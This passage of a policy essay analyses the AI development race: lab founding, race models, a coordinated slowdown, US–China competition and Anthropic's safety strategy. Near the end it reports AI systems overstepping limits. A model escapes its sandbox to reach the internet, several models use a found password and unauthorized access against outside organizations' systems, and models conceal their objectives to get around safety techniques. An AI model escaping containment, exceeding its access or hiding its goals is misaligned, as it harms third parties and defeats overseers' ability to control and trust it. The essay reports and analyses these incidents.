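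Musk later proposed taking control of OpenAI so that it could catch up with Google. He left its board in 2018. Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk launched xAI in July 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a superintelligent AI that would be on humanity's side because they agreed that AI could wipe out humanity.

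None of these new labs replaced an old one. DeepMind carried on after OpenAI began, OpenAI carried on after Amodei and Musk left, and by the end of 2023 there were four labs where there had been one. If founding a lab were like taking George's job, the number of labs would have stayed the same.

More labs don't necessarily mean faster progress, because the new ones partly divided up existing researchers. Musk helped recruit key people to OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). When Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, OpenAI gained what Google lost, but Google could hire someone else. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) describes an Iteration Effect, in which the person who would otherwise have had a job takes another one, displacing someone else, and so on. If a new lab hires a hundred researchers and their old employers refill the posts, up to a hundred more people end up working on AI,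 perhaps drawn from physics or finance.

Altman's 2015 email also gives a reason to doubt that the builders were so replaceable. He hoped to recruit many of the "top ~50" people in the field. If those people mattered that much, an effort without them would have been slower, and persuading some of them to do something else might have delayed progress.

Amodei's career raises a similar doubt about his claim that the recipe is simple. He writes in his January essay that he and his Anthropic co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Other researchers would surely have noticed this eventually, but once people could predict that a bigger model would be better, investors had much more reason to pay for one.

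OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest sign that a new lab can speed up an old one. Within a few months, Google had released a rival chatbot and merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. Google would no doubt have released a chatbot eventually, but it had been in much less of a hurry.

The sequence also weakens the strong version of the argument, which requires a founder to predict that his lab will be better than the alternative. Musk helped create OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, then decided he needed an alternative to OpenAI. In an exchange about donations, he had told Altman that he didn't want to fund something that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction", and he later concluded that he had done so. Founders can choose a lab's first staff and its mission statement, but they can't be sure who will run it in ten years or how competition will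 change it.

### A prediction that helps itself come true

Amodei objects that fatalism about doom is self-fulfilling. The same objection could apply to the belief that nobody can slow AI down. People who believe this are less likely to try, and when they start labs instead, they give everyone else more evidence that a slowdown is hopeless.

Something like this seems to have happened in June 2015. Altman was preparing a letter about regulation, but he told Musk the right plan was to hold it until the lab got going. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The letter might have achieved nothing, although Altman suspected more people would support it once it was out. Still, the two men chose to start building before asking for limits, when the race they feared had hardly begun.

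The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei's essay did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. He suspected that Amodei felt unable to raise the subject in public. Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, who thought Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume the situation might be very dangerous until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In the 2026 essay, Amodei made much stronger action depend on better evidence of imminent danger. If everyone waits for that evidence before preparing to slow down, a slowdown may really be infeasible by the time the evidence arrives.

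In January, Amodei allowed for a "slight moderation" of the pace, and by September he was publicly proposing that the labs slow down together. He may have changed his mind about what was possible or about how much slowing was necessary. Either way, the January claim, which seemed to be a fact about technology, was partly about what people like him were willing to attempt.

People tend to say that somebody else will do it when they would lose something by refusing, as Butterflies and Wheels observed in *If I don't do it somebody else will*. Glover accepted that it could be disastrous if everyone felt free to judge for themselves when their participation made no difference, and part of his answer was that some moral truths might be better kept quiet. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on his essay, explains that people would otherwise rationalize all sorts of terrible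 behavior. The lab leaders have instead published the argument in widely read essays, where anyone thinking of starting another lab can use it.

The prediction may still be true. In a bank run, a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw their money is usually right, and she may lose her savings if she waits. Each founder could likewise have been right about the others. But a founder who understands the race has good reason to want an agreement that ends it, just as a depositor who understands bank runs has good reason to want deposit insurance.

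### Would the money and talent have come anyway?

The defender's best reply is that the founders had much less influence than this history suggests. Google was already funding DeepMind before OpenAI existed. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. Computer chips were improving every year for reasons that had little to do with Altman or Amodei. Amodei estimates that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and investors would have found somebody to fund for a share of that.

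Anthropic's growth supports this. Its annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. If Anthropic hadn't existed, most of its customers would probably have bought a similar product from another company. But investors can also see from that growth how much money there is in building frontier models, so Anthropic's success may have brought in capital sooner.

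Nobody can measure how much these companies sped up AI, because the last decade can't be rerun without them. Someone would very likely have built powerful AI eventually, but that doesn't establish the argument's first step, that others would have built it at about the same time. "Nearly as fast" could mean a month later or two years later, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two more years would cut the chance of extinction from 25 percent to 15, with the risk falling evenly over that time. A lab that brought superintelligence forward by six months would then add 2.5 percentage points of risk, or about 200 million expected deaths. Its safety work would have to reduce the risk by more than that for the strong version of the argument to apply.

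The reply is more convincing from some labs than from others. It is weakest for OpenAI, which entered when there was one well-funded rival and a small pool of experts. Anthropic's founders had better grounds for thinking others would build regardless, because GPT-3 had already shown that the approach worked and both OpenAI and Google could continue without them. By the time Musk started xAI, ChatGPT had been out for eight months and investors were eager to put money into AI. His lab probably made the least difference to whether the race happened, though having many competitors already in it is a poor reason to join.

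The leaders now face a different choice from the one they faced as founders. If Anthropic or OpenAI closed tomorrow, competitors would offer its researchers jobs within days, and its methods would still be known. That makes the claim that someone else would build it more plausible in 2026 than it was in 2015, even if the labs are partly the reason. A leader can regret having started and still believe that leaving now would achieve little. To judge whether slowing down would achieve more, he would need to know how rivals would respond.

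## Whether one lab or one country can slow the race

If one lab slows down, its rivals may overtake it, or they may feel safe enough to slow down too. The outcome depends partly on how close the race is and how much the rivals would mind losing.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how careful competing teams would be if the first very powerful AI were a great prize. It has these rules:

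- Each team has a capability, c, which covers its talent, money and other resources.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions.
- Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins.
- The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

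Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning would be worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth s × (1 − e). The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as s is below Δ / e. The leader can raise s to Δ / e, but the follower will undercut it if s goes any higher.

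This gives the following chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Mild enmity (e = 0.25) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A leader with an advantage of 0.25 could take a quarter of the possible precautions and still tie with a follower that took none.

According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. When the teams know each other's capabilities, extra teams raise the danger by narrowing the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams but only a sixth with five.

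The model's most surprising result is that disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. If two teams with e = 1 know neither team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they know both, the chance averages 67 percent. A team that knows it is slightly behind can take the lead with a small cut in safety, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

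The teams in this model choose once and can't make a deal. As a result, two equally capable teams with e = 1 take no precautions, which makes disaster certain. They would do much better if they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that labs are unlikely to race to the bottom on safety because they would all prefer alternatives like this one, or an enforced agreement to publish safety research. He is probably right about what they would prefer, but the coin toss works only if someone can make the loser drop out.

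The model also gives too much weight to who wins. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, before any lab had won the race, and a lab in third place could cause a much worse accident. Precautions also don't always slow a company down, since customers will pay for an AI model that reliably does what they ask.

Real competitors can also respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, as the model predicts, but players also considered their opponent's earlier choices. The players were not running companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but if lab leaders behave at all similarly, one lab's caution could make another more careful, provided the other can see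 it.

### Two kinds of race

Whether a deal could work depends on what a lab would do if its rival actually slowed down. The table ranks the outcomes for one lab from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under two sets of preferences.

| What happens | A lab that always prefers to race | A lab that would slow down if its rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
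| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

A lab with the preferences in the middle column should race whatever its rival does, because 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A lab with the preferences in the right-hand column should race if its rival races and slow down if its rival slows down. This is an assurance game. Two labs with these preferences could race each other to disaster even though each would prefer that both slow down.

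In an assurance game, good evidence that a rival has slowed down may be enough to persuade a lab to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by racing when its rival has slowed down, so a deal also needs penalties for breaking it. For companies, those penalties would normally come from a law, but countries have to rely on treaties and threats.

Even in an assurance game, a lab may need to be very sure that its rival will slow down too. If the numbers in the right-hand column measure how good each outcome is, slowing down makes sense when the chance of that is above 50 percent. If being left behind is much worse, so that the 1 becomes −7, the chance must be above 90 percent.

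Most of what the leaders said in September 2026 fits the assurance game. Amodei wanted the labs to slow down together, so that none would lose ground commercially. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed in July, cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

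But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, because it would want its rivals to do so even if it planned to keep going itself. Letting evaluators in is better evidence that a lab would slow down too, because a lab that intends to cheat has more to lose from being inspected. Altman's promise to let them in is therefore better evidence than his agreement with Amodei, and Musk's post is hardly evidence at all.

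Amodei has compared the race between countries to a prisoner's dilemma. He told ChinaTalk that it would be rational for the United States and China to keep advancing the technology, given its economic and military value, unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that the case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma, but they think it gets the payoffs wrong. They argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it makes a catastrophe more likely and encourages its opponents to race too. A recent model by Fudenberg and Koh supports the idea that the size of the danger can change the incentive to race. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes it, two firms facing a shared risk of disaster can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

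A lab leader who believes AI has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that slowing down would greatly reduce that chance, should usually prefer a joint slowdown to racing ahead alone. If he wouldn't slow down even with proof that his rivals had, he either places an extremely high value on winning or doesn't believe what he says about the danger.

### What stands in the way of assurance

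Before anyone can verify a slowdown, the labs have to agree on what counts as one. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions limits based on models' capabilities, computing power, or how a company divides its resources between current products and new systems. The choice matters because a lab could keep an impressive-sounding promise without slowing down much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay fully automating that research by about two months.

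Amodei wants evaluators to work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks, so that they could examine models and records that outsiders would never see. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) doubts that anyone could verify a global pause. Inspectors can look for the missile silos and other large facilities that nuclear weapons need, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data center, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Embedded evaluators would help with companies that let them in, but not with a secret government project.

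What the evaluators report also matters. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to maintain. Both could be right, because Armstrong's model has no agreement to verify. An evaluator might avoid both problems by confirming that a lab was staying within the limits without revealing how close the lab's rivals were to catching up.

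The second obstacle is antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A pact to develop better models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rival labs discuss safety. Constantin noted that the European Union has no equivalent, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The prospect of a long lawsuit could deter companies from making a safety agreement, even if a court would eventually allow it.

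David Sacks, who now chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks this is an excuse. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so if they didn't want superintelligence to exist, they could simply "agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed a government approval process, arguing that product liability already disciplines companies by making them pay for harm their products cause.

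Sacks has a point, since the two leading labs would probably slow the whole frontier if each slowed down on its own. But he tells them to agree and then calls the agreement a cartel, which is the accusation they would need legal protection from. Liability doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but nobody could sue after an extinction.

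Investors make it harder for a lab to slow down alone. Fudan's analysis notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on June 1, 2026, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Three days later it published a report calling for leading labs to slow or pause together, and on June 9 it released two new models. The report had said that a pause by one lab would achieve much less, so releasing the models didn't contradict it. But people who buy shares at that price expect rapid growth, and a chief executive who slows down alone has to explain to them why customers are leaving for a competitor. A joint slowdown would remove much of that difficulty. It might even please investors in the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to catch up, which is one reason critics distrust the proposal.

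The last obstacle is that some labs may stay out, and Leicht and Singer warn that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers who are trying to act responsibly may disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may then decide for everybody. For example, if five labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent.

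According to Fudan's analysis, a deal would also miss thousands of startups, university laboratories and open-source developers. They matter less at first, because few of them can afford enough computing power to train a frontier model. A deal that covered only the biggest companies could therefore slow the race for a while, but it would have less effect as the same capabilities became cheaper to build.

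### How much time America's lead allows

The biggest potential holdout is China. In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would be gravely dangerous. Chinese developers might lose control of their systems because they take fewer precautions than American companies. If they kept control, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

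Many people in Washington share at least the second fear. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown, Trump rejected it, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In the 2013 model's terms, both men are describing a high value of e, which makes even a fairly comfortable lead unsafe.

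The lead is easiest to measure in computing power. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's policy paper cites an analysis expecting Huawei to reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Comparing the two chipmakers understates what Chinese labs can use, because they also get Nvidia chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage over China at about tenfold.

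A tenfold advantage in computing power would amount to a lead of about 20 months if labs quadrupled their computing power every year. Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's chips would suggest, which Anthropic attributes partly to chip smuggling and to the use of American computing power through foreign data centers. The American lead is therefore probably shorter in models than in chips. Lifland thinks the lead is nowhere near long enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

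Amodei's plan is to gain an extra year or two for alignment work. If the American lead were eight months, by his own rule democracies could slow down by only eight months without China's cooperation. Gaining the rest of the time would require lengthening the lead or reaching an agreement with Beijing.

Ordinary precautions would slow AI development much less than a long pause. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would slow progress by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Competition with China is therefore not a good reason to skip a few weeks of testing, though it is a serious objection to pausing alone for several years.

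### Lengthening the lead with export controls

Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In September, Amodei asked the government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centers. In November, he backed three bills on the subject.

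If the controls work, American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead. They haven't yet had to decide whether to do that, and if they use the extra time to get further ahead instead, the controls will have done nothing for safety.

The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who thought he wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei openly tries to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

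Xiang describes the plan accurately. Amodei could reply that China has little reason to negotiate while it expects to catch up, so controls might make it more willing to. But controls might instead convince Beijing that a slowdown would keep it behind for good. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before the American advantage became permanent.

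### Racing to stay ahead

Even without a war, trying to stay ahead can leave less time for safety work, though the lead was supposed to provide more. The time available is roughly the time until somebody could build a dangerous system, plus however much of its lead the front-runner is willing to give up by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that America could race and reach that point in two years with a nine-month lead, or go more slowly and reach it in four years with a three-month lead. If it used its whole lead for safety work in both cases, researchers would have two years and nine months if it raced, and four years and three months if it went more slowly.

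Amodei's rule also assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their present speed if American ones slowed down. But *America First*, a newsletter post presented as speculation, suggests that foreign labs build partly on the public capabilities of American models, so a coordinated American slowdown might slow them too. If every month of American delay held Chinese labs back by half a month, an eight-month lead would allow a sixteen-month slowdown. The length of a safe slowdown depends heavily on this fraction, which nobody seems to know.

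Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as something that could escape human control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. This isn't quite fair, because the first danger Amodei mentions is that Chinese developers would fail at alignment. But Bauschard is right that if nobody can control superintelligence, it matters much less which country builds it first, and both governments should be less afraid of losing and more afraid of the race.

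Lifland would instead have America pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This plan uses part of America's lead to find out whether China would agree to slow down. It is a gamble because America would lose that part of its lead if negotiations failed, though researchers could still use the time for safety work.

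### Whether China would take part

Beijing's first response was discouraging. Besides the commerce ministry's complaint, the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". But the officials were responding to an American executive who had asked for tighter restrictions on China in the same essay, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat an offer of equal limits. Leicht and Singer doubt that this position is permanent and think it may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

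The two governments are at least talking. Before a US–China dialogue on AI planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw signs that progress was possible, though it did not expect a treaty. It urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Amodei wrote in November that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war and give officials some practice at reporting failures to each other, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

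Less evidence is available about the Chinese labs themselves. Fudan's analysis, which comes from a university rather than a developer, treats Anthropic's proposal as unenforceable and mainly a marketing exercise. American leaders therefore can't count on Chinese labs to join a slowdown, but Beijing's refusal of this plan doesn't prove that it would refuse every other one, particularly while the US government is refusing too.

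## The case for a safety-focused company at the frontier

As long as no agreement slows the AI race, it matters which labs are in it. Anthropic's founders believed that a lab that cared more about safety than its rivals and stayed near the frontier could make the whole field less dangerous, even after accounting for any acceleration it caused.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the early version of the case. The company admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably, and that competition might push companies or countries to deploy systems they couldn't trust. It might have preferred AI to arrive over centuries, but it thought people should prepare for the future they expect. A major reason it gave for its existence was that safety research needs frontier models, and therefore an organization that can work with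 them and puts safety first.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a more ambitious plan in which Anthropic would publish safety methods that other companies could adopt, set an example that rivals would want to match, tell the public about the risks and argue for sensible laws. He calls the effect on rivals a race to the top, and says this doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

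In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) described Anthropic's idea as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Bau has always believed in the company, but he admitted that this reasoning had sounded odd to him, and even convenient. In Amodei's version, Anthropic doesn't need to win, which is easier to defend but makes it harder to see why the company should try so hard to be first.

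Anthropic could lower the risk through its research, its example to other labs, its influence on law, or the careful people it attracts to the work, and any one of these could succeed even if the others fail.

### Research that needs the strongest models

*Core views* gives several reasons why safety researchers need large models. The most serious problems, such as a model deceiving its makers, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on capable models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's success changes as models grow. If future models will be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably come only from experiments on large models.

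Even if all of that is right, it justifies founding a lab only if researchers can't get access to frontier models some other way, and if their work removes more risk than the lab adds by training the models.

Access to frontier models was a good reason to found a lab in 2021, when an outside researcher had little hope of examining a lab's best model in detail. It is a weaker reason now, partly because Anthropic itself has proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. If all the labs did so, safety researchers could study frontier models without anyone founding another company to build them. A defender could answer that evaluators can examine a model but can't order an expensive training run to test a new method. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that research isn't enough, because someone has to know how to put it into real products quickly.

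The best evidence that such research produces findings comes from April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and worked out a multi-step attack to reach the open internet. Bau recounts that Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, found out from an email the model sent while he was having lunch in a park. Anthropic gave the model first to organizations that defend computer systems, so they could prepare before Anthropic's rivals built something similar.

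Anthropic discovered this danger by building a model that posed it. The early warning was very valuable if another lab was about to train an equally capable model and would have noticed less. But if the nearest rival was a year away, Anthropic made the danger arrive sooner, then gave the world time to prepare for it.

Anthropic's testing has also gone wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but the tests still affected organizations outside the company.

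Five years of safety research at the frontier have produced useful methods, but the research may not be keeping up with the models. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said in September that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models also do a growing share of the safety research, so a misaligned one could undermine the work meant to catch it.

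### Practices that spread to rivals

Amodei uses hiring to explain the race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his account. It is believable, though, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

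This reduces the risk only if rivals lose something by lacking a practice and copy its substance as well as its name. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work at all. Amodei's story about candidates supplies an explanation, and there are also a few cases with dates.

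The clearest example of Anthropic influencing its rivals is the responsible scaling policy it published in September 2023, which requires stricter precautions as models reach defined levels of danger. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei said that the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI published its version that December and Google DeepMind the following May, so the order fits his account. But the British government deserves some of the credit, because it had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic has since rewritten its own policy, and rivals that followed it in making commitments could also follow it in weakening them.

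Embedded evaluators spread faster, at least in what companies pledged. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The alarm over Coxon's resignation that month may have persuaded him as much as Anthropic's example did. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

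In a passage of his January essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also claims that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI. Rivals had a practical reason to be interested, because the method reduces the need for human feedback, which is slow and costs money.

None of these practices is much of a burden on a company. Publishing a policy is cheap, and training a model with less human labor may even save money. Outside evaluators are more of a nuisance, but they don't stop anyone from building. A lab that slows down, however, gives its rivals an advantage instead of putting pressure on them, because customers tend to buy the better model and ambitious researchers like to work on the biggest one. The race to the top is therefore least likely to get labs to slow down, which Amodei now considers essential. He seems to accept this, since he wants a law to control the pace.

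### Influence on law

A frontier lab could help pass better laws if lawmakers listen to it more than to academics and campaigners, and it asks them for stricter rules than they would otherwise write. If it instead uses its influence to weaken a strong bill, it makes the law worse.

Anthropic has both supported AI regulation and sought to weaken it. Amodei writes that the company has long advocated risk assessment requirements for commercial models. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A year earlier it asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, a stronger California bill about catastrophic harm. It then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic argued against SB 1047 by calling for narrow, "surgical" intervention,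 when he thought the bill was already remarkably surgical. A defender can say that a milder bill had a better chance of passing, and SB 53 did pass, but it is hard to know whether California would have accepted a stronger law if Anthropic had pushed for one.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has studied tech executives' manifestos for years, writes that he thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes. But Karpf argues that Amodei has only ever wanted regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making the whole industry adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

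This complaint describes what the race to the top is supposed to do. A careful company adopts a practice voluntarily, shows that it is workable, and then asks the government to require it of everyone. Such a law will cost that company less than it costs the others. So we can't tell from Anthropic's support for rules it already follows whether it is acting for the public or for itself. Its support for rules that would hurt it is better evidence of its motives.

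One of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, might hurt Anthropic quite a lot. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. If Amodei campaigns for a strict limit that also binds Anthropic, that will be better evidence of good faith than anything the company has done on audits. If the details turn out to permit whatever Anthropic was planning anyway, Karpf will have been right.

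Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would work. Bank supervisors have power because the government puts them there and can fine the bank. An evaluator invited by the company has neither advantage. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

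Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by calling for a law requiring evaluators instead of relying on companies' goodwill. The law would still have to specify who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they may take a job at the lab the following year.

Being at the frontier doesn't guarantee that a government will listen. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The Pentagon would have had no interest in a lab without a frontier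 model, but having one has not yet been enough for Anthropic to win the dispute.

### Careful people

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company now has more than 5,000 employees and that, according to former employees and others who know it, it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

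Attracting careful people lowers the risk if they do more good at Anthropic than they would elsewhere. Many of them might otherwise have worked at a university, advised a government or stayed out of the industry, rather than joining a careless lab. Hiring worried people also doesn't guarantee that they will work on what worries them. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. If the promise of safety persuades a talented person to do that job when he would otherwise have refused, it speeds up AI development.

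He eventually refused anyway, and gave up his shares to leave. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In November, outside Anthropic's headquarters, he joined more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Hubinger's decision to stay is one reply to Coxon. If everyone who shares their fears left, the people making decisions about the next model would on average be less afraid of it. This reply works as long as worried employees can still change those decisions. If they can't, they mainly make the company look more careful than it is.

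Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic makes the world safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 25 percent without the company and is 20 percent with it. Since Anthropic may well be the first to build superintelligence, it could account for 12 of those 20 points, more than all its rivals combined. The researchers may well mean something harsher, but the claim as quoted doesn't refute Anthropic's strategy.

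The same goes for the "MisAnthropic Statement", which says that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that its signers include Nobel and Turing Prize winners as well as Beff Jezos, a leading voice in a movement to speed up AI development. People who disagree that much can hardly have signed for the same reason. Someone can also believe that no company building superintelligence is safe and still prefer that Anthropic be one of them. But the statement does damage the strategy in practice, because a company that wants to lead by example needs outsiders to think the example is good.

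### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In the earliest example, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told his CFR audience that the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI started that race when it released ChatGPT that November.

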